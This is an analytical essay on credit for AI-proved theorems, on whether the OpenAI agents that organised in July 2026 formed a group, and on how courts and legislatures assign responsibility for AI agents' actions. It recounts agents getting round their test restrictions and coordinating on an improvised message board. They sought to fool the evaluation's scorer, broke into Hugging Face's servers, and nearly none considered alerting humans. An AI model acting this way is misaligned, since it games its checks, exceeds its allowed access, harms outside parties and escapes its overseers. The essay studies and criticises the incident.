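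Sharing the work among many people doesn't create such a gap by itself. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) describes the original classification of finite simple groups as possibly the first example of mathematics on an industrial scale. About a hundred mathematicians, many of whom spent years on difficult work, each proved a small part, and together these parts made up the whole proof. In the Fermat run, humans contributed much less than the whole, and agents that stopped running when they finished did the rest. Such agents can't take pride in the theorem, just as they couldn't enter into a joint commitment.

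The obvious reply is that directing the work is an achievement too. Film directors get credit for films they don't appear in, and laboratory heads get credit for experiments that other people ran. Anthropic says that on its own teams, people set the strategy and Claude carries it out. When Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, two groups that checked the proof wrote "We congratulate him on this achievement" (Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*). They evidently thought one person could deserve congratulation for a 17-million-line proof that no one could read in full.

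This reply is strongest when directing requires skill and the directions make a difference. Choosing a problem often requires skill, because a mathematician has to judge which of many obscure questions is interesting and within reach. But these four projects all took on well-known problems, and it takes little insight to think that Fermat's Last Theorem is worth formalising. It takes more insight to see that formalising it might be possible this year. Peng was right to test that, although the result went further than Peng expected.

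Axiom's staff have the best claim to credit as directors, because they planned the route, supervised the agents and worked with outside experts when the published proof failed. Their claim covers only the formalisation, and the hundred mathematicians keep the credit for the classification. Peng has a weaker claim to the Fermat proof but a strong one to Prove2Me, which he and his colleagues designed and which enabled the agents to succeed after they had been failing. So there is an achievement gap for the proof, though people can still claim credit for some of the work behind it.

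Pagano's claim to credit depends on what the guidance was. Suggesting an idea essential to the argument could be a major achievement, even if it took one sentence. Encouraging the agents to continue would not be, and the harness in Anthropic's second run did that automatically, sending 19 reminders to keep going.

The Yang–Mills case fits the argument least well. Danaher and Nyholm are concerned with people whose work a machine takes over, but the people with a complaint here had finished their part before the model started. Their achievement is no smaller than it was. OpenAI failed to acknowledge it, an ordinary fault in scholarship that can be remedied by citing them. By contrast, in its log of the Fermat run, Anthropic credits the human projects from which the agents adapted 106 files.

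The argument that people deserve credit because they direct the agents may also weaken with time. Hong, who is also Axiom's chief executive, told Mehta that an in-house expert at first taught the agents a human sense of taste, but that they have since picked it up on their own. If agents become good at choosing problems and planning routes to a proof, people will need another basis for claiming credit, possibly understanding. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, in The Indian Express, reports a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. The Fermat agents published their proof without comments, and nobody has refereed it as mathematics, so someone who explained it well enough for others to build on it would have achieved something the agents did not.

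### Should credit and blame follow the same rule?

A small share of the work seems to be enough to blame a team for announcing a faulty proof, but not enough to credit them with a correct one. Suppose Anthropic had announced the Fermat proof without recompiling it, and the proof had turned out to have a gap. We would blame Peng's team for the false announcement, even though they had written none of the faulty mathematics. Yet when the proof is right, having written none of it is a good reason to deny them credit.

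Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), including Danaher and Nyholm, defend a view of this kind in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*. They argue that people who use a language model can be fully to blame for harmful text while deserving less credit for good text than if they had written it themselves. The main reason is that carelessness can be enough for blame, while credit usually takes effort or skill. A person who leaves a proof to agents can therefore be blamed for failing to check it, but does not earn credit merely by letting them work.

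There is also a practical reason. Someone who is harmed needs another party to put it right, so it matters a great deal if nobody is responsible, but a theorem remains true and useful even if nobody gets a prize for it.

One objection is that the comparison judges two different acts. We blame the team for not checking the proof when it is wrong, but ask whether they deserve credit for writing it when it is correct. If we ask about checking in both cases, the answers match, because the team does deserve credit for recompiling 29,511 proofs before calling the theorem formalised. The objection is right about checking, but a team that skips the check is still responsible for the whole false announcement, while a team that does the check can claim credit only for checking.

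An asymmetric rule can be unfair to people in weak positions. Someone in a moral crumple zone would take the blame for a machine's failures and might get no credit for its successes. The rule is reasonable for Peng's team, who could recompile the proof and did, but it would be harsh on the wholesaler's finance manager.

The case for treating credit and blame differently is also much weaker for companies than for individuals. A developer chooses the model, trains it, sets its limits and profits from its use, whether the model proves a theorem or deletes a database. If the developer takes credit for its model's proof, it can't reasonably describe the same model as an independent party when something goes wrong.

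## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents that each had their own cybersecurity task and were supposed to have no contact with one another. Unlike Anthropic with its thousand agents, OpenAI gave them no shared goal or lead. The agents got round their restrictions, found one another, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to work together, so the incident is unusually good evidence about whether AI agents can form a group that acts.

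### From a request for help to a division of labour

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the agents' organisation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help on a message board it had improvised. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

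Each task asked an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents soon worked out how to produce this proof for any task without exploiting the flaw. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the proof. They therefore looked for a general way to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed with the proofs they could already produce.

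On 9 July, the agent that had started the board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger compute budget. While it was active, this successor sent roughly 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Other agents, however, were the main coordinators of the attack.

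The agents also developed rules for working together. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" was in charge of a shared resource. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest.

On 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers and told the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. Many recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. One decided the attack was malicious and stayed out. Another kept going but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

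### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

By their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The third visit brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more,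 so the record for that week is nearly complete. They could not run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that it exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Such a bias would matter here because the agents' coordination is in question. The message counts are probably more reliable than the stories of loyalty and sacrifice, because GPT-5.6 Sol selected most of those stories.

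### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The company's technical report describes a second warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

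In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service that hosted the board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for this response didn't know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

So some of OpenAI's employees had information that others needed. The wholesaler's subagents had the same problem with the café's dispute. OpenAI is a much better candidate for a group agent than the wholesaler's software, but it too acted without combining what its members knew. That is a reason to criticise the company, which concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says that it was not running its software for monitoring agents' reasoning on these evaluations, and that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the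 agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues did not check that claim.

OpenAI's choice of tasks also mattered. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

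OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. During training, some agents without that tool found their own ways to communicate, and the training rewarded this. OpenAI thinks this made the agents more likely to come up with the idea of a message board in July.

| Function | The evaluation | The attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests | An agent posts a way to get data from Hugging Face |
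| Decision | OpenAI chooses the tasks, budgets and safeguards | Each agent decides whether to join, and several coordinators assign parts |
| Execution | Each agent works on its own task | About 700 agents share the work |
| Control | OpenAI can stop the run, but is not monitoring the agents' reasoning | Agents use holds and vetoes, and Hugging Face shuts them out on 13 July |

No person appears in the second column until Hugging Face's staff intervene. The wholesaler's café had a similar column, but in that case a person had at least given the orchestrator the job of writing to customers.

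### Did the group have a goal of its own?

List and Pettit's theory requires a goal that belongs to the group. OpenAI had given each agent only the goal of passing one task, and nobody had asked for a trick that would work on every task. Yet most of the activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack was a search for such a trick.

The agents could still have been acting for themselves, each wanting the same thing. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and a general cheat would work for it as well as for everyone else. The investigators had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 as mentioning helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check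 these labels carefully, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in the agents' motives.

But individual goals don't explain everything the agents did. Some set up experiments that would send results to the board only after their own runs had ended. One of them noted that it would never see the results and called the experiment altruistic. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this, especially since a faulty experiment could make the agent fail. The investigators also noticed no free-riding, where an agent works on its own task and leaves the common projects to others.

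The group therefore seems to have had a goal, in the modest sense that members sometimes pursued it even when this hindered their own goals. For most agents, most of the time, the same actions served both goals, so the record can't show which one motivated them.

### Could it keep its judgments consistent?

Unlike the wholesaler's subagents, which had no way to notice that they disagreed about the café, the agents on the board could notice their disagreements and sometimes made good use of them. When their virtual computers began to reset without warning, an early theory was that memory errors were the cause. Other agents posted counterexamples, and the theory lost support. One agent then predicted the next wave of resets from very little data, and others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong.

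Vetoes could also settle disagreements. One agent considered emailing the researcher who owned a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. It is strange that the group ruled out this email when nearly every member went on to break into a company's servers.

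The agents also had no procedure that bound the whole group. Any agent could post a VETO or a GO, and it was often unclear whose decision counted. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Another complained that its peers had ignored its requests to pause. In a case that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task. A second agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first proceeded as though someone with authority had approved.

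The group's most important belief, that the scorer would check the agents' methods, was false, and the group's structure made the mistake hard to correct. An agent normally stopped running when it submitted its answer. If one had submitted the simple cheat and passed, it could not have told the others, so the group could not have learned from it the way a firm can learn from an employee whose gamble pays off.

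Small teams on the board did fairly well on List and Pettit's test because they could raise a conflict, settle it and act on the result, but the 1,200 agents as a whole did badly.

### Were the agents committed to one another?

On Bratman's account, agents share an intention only if their plans mesh and they are aware of each other's intentions. The board made this possible because any agent could read what the others were doing, which the wholesaler's briefs did not allow.

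In one case, a file disappeared from a team's shared storage, and the agent that owned it did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown to give others time to object, and then uploaded the copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate for taking over and said that it would hold its own changes and keep watch. If the transcript fairly reflects what happened, the two agents adjusted their actions to each other's to achieve a joint result.

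Gilbert's condition is harder to meet, because a joint commitment gives the others a right to complain if someone backs out. An agent called KAM1196A came close. It had agreed to an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, and wrote, "We should obey collective." Later it tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent told it to honour its commitment, and KAM1196A decided to go ahead, citing fairness among its reasons. (The investigators were not certain that it did.)

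This looks like a complaint about a broken promise and a response to it, but a sacrifice is weak evidence of commitment when the agent making it has little to lose. The other agent also argued that KAM1196A had nothing to lose, since the scorer would disqualify it anyway, while the results could save hundreds of others. Recruiters for these experiments often looked for agents with little budget left, and many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances. One agent with a large budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its prospects might be close to zero.

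Agents could also abandon commitments easily. The agent that first proposed experiments on the scorer prepared one of its own, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too high. OpenAI quotes agents that saw the attack, called it unethical and left. On Gilbert's account, jointly committed people can't release themselves in this way, although agents that had never agreed to the attack were free to refuse it. The best evidence of joint commitment covers only a few pairs and teams, not everyone who used the board.

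### What happened when members left?

The board continued after the first agents left, like a company and unlike most crowds. When its founder ran low on budget, the successor inherited the founder's notes and projects, and other agents that arrived later adopted the conventions they found there.

A bigger loss came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The agents that stopped included all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, and the attack wound down. The decline doesn't show that the group depended on its leaders, because so many ordinary members stopped at the same time.

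Some of the organisation carried on. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, a new coordinator introduced cryptographic signatures so that agents could prove who had written a message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. After the period the investigators studied, a later wave of agents found the board and adopted the signatures too.

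OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July, but agents built another within about two days. They couldn't have read the old messages, so whatever carried over most likely came from the model's training. The July board had some of two kinds of continuity: that of a disposition shared by every copy of a model, and that of an institution that keeps its records while its members are replaced.

### More than an aggregate, less than a corporation

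The tests give a mixed result, which fits Grinbaum's (2026) account in *The Hermon Moment*. The paper distinguishes the message board, which was only a place to store text, from "the Board", a social entity that the agents created by using it. Grinbaum describes this entity as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

Grinbaum gives four reasons for treating the Board as an entity. Nobody designed it, and it lasted while individual agents came and went. It was a single group with different roles, such as owners, coordinators and recruiters, and its members treated its demands as reasons to act. Grinbaum calls this last pattern self-transcendence, meaning that the agents produced an order through their own exchanges and then responded to it as if it came from above. For example, an agent that waited because of a HOLD was obeying a rule that agents like itself had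 made up a few days earlier.

The Board fell short of being a corporation because it had no clear membership, no single way of making decisions, and no mechanism for holding it responsible. Grinbaum compares its independence to that of a queue or a market, which exists only because of what individuals do but still constrains them.

The first three reasons give little support for collective agency, since a market is also undesigned, lasting and full of different roles, and few people think that a market acts. The case depends mostly on the fourth reason, and the evidence for it is mainly what agents wrote in their reasoning before they acted. Like the PocketOS agent's explanation, this reasoning may not reflect what produced their behaviour. Grinbaum acknowledges this, and also says that it's unclear how representative the quoted exchanges are, since AI systems helped to select them.

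Grinbaum is more persuasive about how people retold the incident. A story needs a protagonist, and journalists soon wrote about a swarm, a hive mind or a rogue collective. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes agents that "escaped" OpenAI's control. Grinbaum expects people to supply a founding scene as well, and compares this to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon before they break the rules of heaven. Their leader wants the oath because it makes them jointly answerable and he is afraid of being punished alone.

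The transcripts contain no such oath. The first message on the main board was a request for help, and some agents had set up a less popular board about five hours earlier. The coordinator with the most famous role did not lead the attack. Grinbaum worries that once people see the Board as the villain, they will pay less attention to those who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. That worry seems justified. OpenAI says that "no human directed" the agents' actions, which is true, but people at OpenAI had chosen the tasks, decided which safeguards to apply, and let the June run continue.

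### The same model, many times over

A simpler explanation, which needs no Board, is that the agents may have behaved alike because they were nearly identical and had the same problem. Similarly, when it starts to rain, everyone in a street may open an umbrella without doing it together, because they have similar preferences and face the same weather.

The agents were similar. About 95 per cent of those in the attack were instances of one model, and most of the tasks they discussed were ones that no model had solved. They also sometimes had the same idea separately. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox for messages, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent created mailboxes again, apparently without having seen the first. Agents often understood very cryptic messages immediately, and the investigators suggest that this may be because they were copies of the same or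 similar models working on similar tasks. Their similarity also makes the high rate of participation less impressive, because if 533 copies of a model see the same opportunity, their decisions are closer to one decision repeated many times than to 533 people reaching the same conclusion.

The umbrella comparison fails to explain the division of labour. Identical agents in identical positions would all have done the same job, and the messages allowed them to do different ones. The second mailbox also started a custom. Several hours later, another agent looked at a similar mailbox and decided to follow the convention. A more basic custom, starting every message with "zz", was useful because it moved messages to the top of the list. But the investigators think the founder may have got the idea from a file store whose name happened to begin with those letters, in which case later agents were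 following a historical accident.

All this is compatible with the simpler explanation. Drivers who hear the same traffic report take different roads, and the report coordinates them without having any authority over them. The agents may have used the messages in the same way, to learn what others had found and which jobs were taken. On this view, an agent obeyed a HOLD because interfering would have spoiled something useful to it, and the group added only information.

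The agents' similarity also doesn't rule out their being a group. People find it easier to act together when they share a language and a way of thinking, and copies of one model share far more than that. To decide between the two readings, we need to know whether the agents' commitments and rules changed what they did, beyond the effect of the information that came with them.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

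Earlier experiments are consistent with either answer. Grinbaum cites studies in which groups of language models settled on shared conventions that nobody had imposed, and developed norms about enforcing norms. Another study found that a model's judgment could shift depending on the size of the majority against it or how competent the other agents seemed. These studies suggest that agents influence one another, but a model may also shift its judgment because a large majority or a competent peer gives it useful information.

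Research on people has the same difficulty. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews evidence that people's judgments become less varied and less accurate as a group once they can see what others think. Influence can also reinforce itself and send a group in an unpredictable direction. This unpredictability suggests a test, because the simpler reading implies that copies of one model should keep reaching similar outcomes.

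| Experiment | If the group's rules had force of their own | If similar copies reacted alike |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents the same facts, with a HOLD from the recognised owner or from a stranger | They obey the owner more often | They obey both equally, or neither |
| Start ten separate boards with the same model | Each board keeps its own customs, which differ from the others' | Much the same customs appear on every board |
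| Add newcomers that run a different model | They adopt the board's customs, even useless ones | They adopt only what helps with their own tasks |
| Ask agents to keep a promise after it has stopped being useful to anyone | Some keep it, or ask to be released | They drop it |

The first experiment is the most direct. Suppose 80 of 100 agents wait when the owner posts a HOLD, and 30 of 100 wait when a stranger posts the same words with the same explanation. The facts about the work would be the same in both groups, so the difference of 50 would come from the sender's role. The result still wouldn't be quite decisive, because an owner may be more likely to know about problems that the message leaves out. To rule this out, the experimenters would have to tell the agents that the owner knows no more than the stranger.

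The promise test comes closest to what Gilbert means by commitment, and it addresses the main weakness in KAM1196A's case, where keeping the promise also seemed useful. The boards in the second experiment would need to start empty, since even one early post could set the custom for all of them.

Some of this work could use the existing transcripts. Wijk and colleagues could usually tell which agent had written a message, and often which agents had read it. A researcher could therefore compare agents that had read a particular HOLD with similar agents that had not yet read it but otherwise had the same information. The comparison would be imperfect, because agents that read the board more closely may already have been more cooperative. A researcher could also compare the main model with GPT-5.6 Sol, though only 122 of the transcripts in the larger set came from Sol.

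New experiments could replace the cybersecurity test with harmless puzzles on a sealed network, some of them deliberately impossible. Agents could form the same kinds of teams over these puzzles. Grinbaum argues that anyone proposing another such experiment owes the people it could affect an explanation of why it would now be justified. After July, that explanation would have to include who is watching the agents and who can stop them.

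## How courts and legislatures attribute what an AI agent does

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue OpenAI over the July break-in, according to The Indian Express. If he did, a court would have to decide who is responsible for an intrusion that no person ordered, and no court has yet decided how to determine intent in such a case. Attribution is easier when one company owns the software and the software only gives a customer a wrong answer.

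### An airline and its chatbot

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that said the fare could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt paid full price for both the outbound and return flights and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused it.

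In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". (Some retellings, such as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, attribute the phrase "a separate legal entity" to the airline.) Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers.

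Air Canada's better argument was that the correct rule was one click away. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires that someone with a duty of care carelessly made a misleading statement, and that another person reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A customer who ignores an obvious correction may not be relying on the statement reasonably. But Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

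Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers did not need an explanation of the error to find a lack of reasonable care. In principle the rule requires fault, but a company that offers no evidence of its precautions will find it hard to distinguish from strict liability.

An agent can also commit its user to a deal. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted. Under this law, software can make a binding contract for its user even if no person reviewed the contract. If the wholesaler were in one of those states and its system had agreed to accept half the café's bill, the wholesaler would probably have to honour that agreement.

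### When an agent shops on Amazon, who is the visitor?

The AI company Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, or beyond what it was allowed, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

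Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the case depended on how the software works. Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

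Amazon relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that had collected people's Facebook data with their permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had shared their passwords, and that continuing to access the site after a cease-and-desist letter broke the CFAA. Amazon had likewise told Perplexity to stop. Amazon also argued that the Assistant does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had compared it to an efficient human shopper.

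Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. It also questioned Amazon's motives, arguing that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. In March 2026, a federal judge in California sided with Amazon and temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site.

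The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that ban on 4 August 2026. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read this word as covering people and organisations but not software. They called the Assistant a tool. Following the Supreme Court, they took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and concluded that the customer enters Amazon's system with the tool's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not entry. California's own computer-crime law also covers people who cause unauthorised access, but the judges thought the claim under it would fail for the same reason.

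They also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the CFAA could make criminals of ordinary customers who used an agent, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for civil claims (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Courts generally resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

If the Assistant is a tool, it can't be the visitor, but either the customer or Perplexity still could be, because both are involved in using it. Which one it is seems to depend mostly on where the software runs. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and logged in from there, the same shopping trip might count as access by Perplexity, even though the customer would hardly notice the difference. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users,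 and to treat the provider as the actor if it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined.

| Function | Moffatt's flights | Shopping with Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Moffatt asks about bereavement fares | A customer tells the Assistant to find an item |
| Decision | Moffatt buys at full price, relying on the chatbot | Perplexity's servers select the steps |
| Execution | Moffatt books the flights | The browser on the customer's computer carries out the steps |
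| Control | Air Canada could check the chatbot's answers against its own policy | The customer can stop the Assistant, and Amazon can set terms for its customers |

Like Perplexity, SCHUFA only sent information that another party acted on, in this case a bank, but the CJEU held that SCHUFA had made a decision. The two rulings are compatible because Article 22 of the GDPR regulates decisions and the CFAA regulates entry to computers. Perplexity would be responsible for much more under a law about decisions.

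The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, for example under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Being the legal visitor therefore has a drawback for customers, because Amazon could try to enforce those terms against them.

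On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court because the appeal concerned only the temporary ban.

Congress could change the outcome for large platforms. In June, Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill that would let customers of platforms with at least 50 million US users choose their own agent, which would owe them a duty of loyalty (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). If the bill passed, Amazon would have to admit such agents on fair terms, regardless of who counted as the visitor.

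### A break-in that nobody intended

Perplexity's customers asked the Assistant to shop, but nobody asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. If those agents were also tools, only OpenAI was using them, which makes it easier to say who accessed Hugging Face's servers. But the CFAA also requires intent, and OpenAI intended to run a cybersecurity test, not to enter another company's systems.

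Treating the agents as tools makes intent harder to establish. Dickinson Wright cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it and not as an agent in the legal sense. The firm considers this bad for companies, because they can't claim that their software acted on its own. But it also helps a company accused of an intentional wrong, because an instrument has no state of mind for a court to attribute to the company. If employees had written, as many of OpenAI's agents did, that the attack was outside their task, a court might have attributed their state of mind to their employer.

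A court could look for intent in the people who made the software. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a Singapore case decided this way. After a glitch at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to reverse the trades, arguing that B2C2 had known they were a mistake. The majority of the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no knowledge of a mistake, and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge would have considered what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

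Neither approach fits the attack on Hugging Face well. Whoever trained OpenAI's models presumably had no plan to attack Hugging Face, so a court that followed the majority would find no intent. A court that followed the dissenting judge would consider that any engineer watching the attack would have known the agents had no permission. But nobody was watching, and a court that treated what someone would have known as intent would be punishing carelessness as a deliberate crime. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts at a Washington panel in October warned against assuming criminal intent in this way, though they noted that some criminal laws require only recklessness.

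Negligence law avoids the problem because liability depends on what a company should have done, not on what it intended. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a loss. It could point to the June warning and the lack of monitoring of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring software would have raised the alarm before the agents got in, which would help Hugging Face argue that the missing monitoring made a difference.

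IMDA explains that negligence law generally requires a defendant to have foreseen the type of harm, not the way it came about. This weakens OpenAI's natural defence, which would be that nobody could have foreseen 700 agents attacking a company to learn how a test scored them. Agents trained to exploit software flaws might well get into computers they shouldn't, even if their reason was surprising. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, similarly disputes the common assumption that AI's unpredictability defeats claims about causation.

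The defence will also become less convincing as incidents accumulate. Anthropic has said its models had breached three companies' systems since April, and Meta has reported that one of its models hacked a company during a test. Meta says Irregular, a contractor that evaluates its models, had given the model internet access by mistake. The victim in such a case could sue both the developer and the contractor, and each could try to recover its losses from the other.

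Under product liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness, but it would have to show that the AI was a defective product. US courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go forward against Character Technologies, which makes chatbots. Hugging Face's claim would also be harder to make because the main model in the attack was for OpenAI's internal research. A claim would be easier if a customer had bought an agent that then broke into somebody's server.

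Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits that others have filed against OpenAI in the meantime. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is suing partly under the California computer-crime law that Amazon used unsuccessfully. Perplexity's defence won't help OpenAI, which has no customer to whom it could attribute the access, but the nonprofit still has to meet the law's requirement of knowing conduct. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

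### Rules made in advance

Legislators and companies have tried to settle some of these questions before a dispute arises. Their rules have very different effects.

| | Who answers | For what | On what proof | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI | Harm that existing law already covers | The usual proof, but "the AI did it" is no defence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
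| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators and developers of AI agents | Hacking | Recklessness for operators, missing safeguards for developers | Announced on 1 October 2026, not law |
| Singapore's discussion paper | Undecided | Civil losses | Fault under negligence, or harm without fault under strict liability | No legal force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly manufacturers | Injury, and damage to private property or data | A defect that caused the harm | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
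| Vendor terms | The business customer | The AI's mistakes | The contract | Bind only the companies that agreed to them |

California's AB 316 comes close to turning the *Moffatt* ruling into a statute by barring defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes this as part of a wider tendency to hold the people and organisations behind an agent accountable. But the law doesn't create a new kind of claim, and a company can still argue that its conduct didn't lead to the injury or that others share responsibility.

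The law doesn't let a developer excuse itself merely because the agent acted independently, but the developer can still argue that it took every reasonable precaution and that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Much the same facts support both defences, so it may be hard to tell the forbidden one from the permitted one. In a negligence case, the plaintiff still has to show what the developer did wrong.

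The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would change what a plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block offences.

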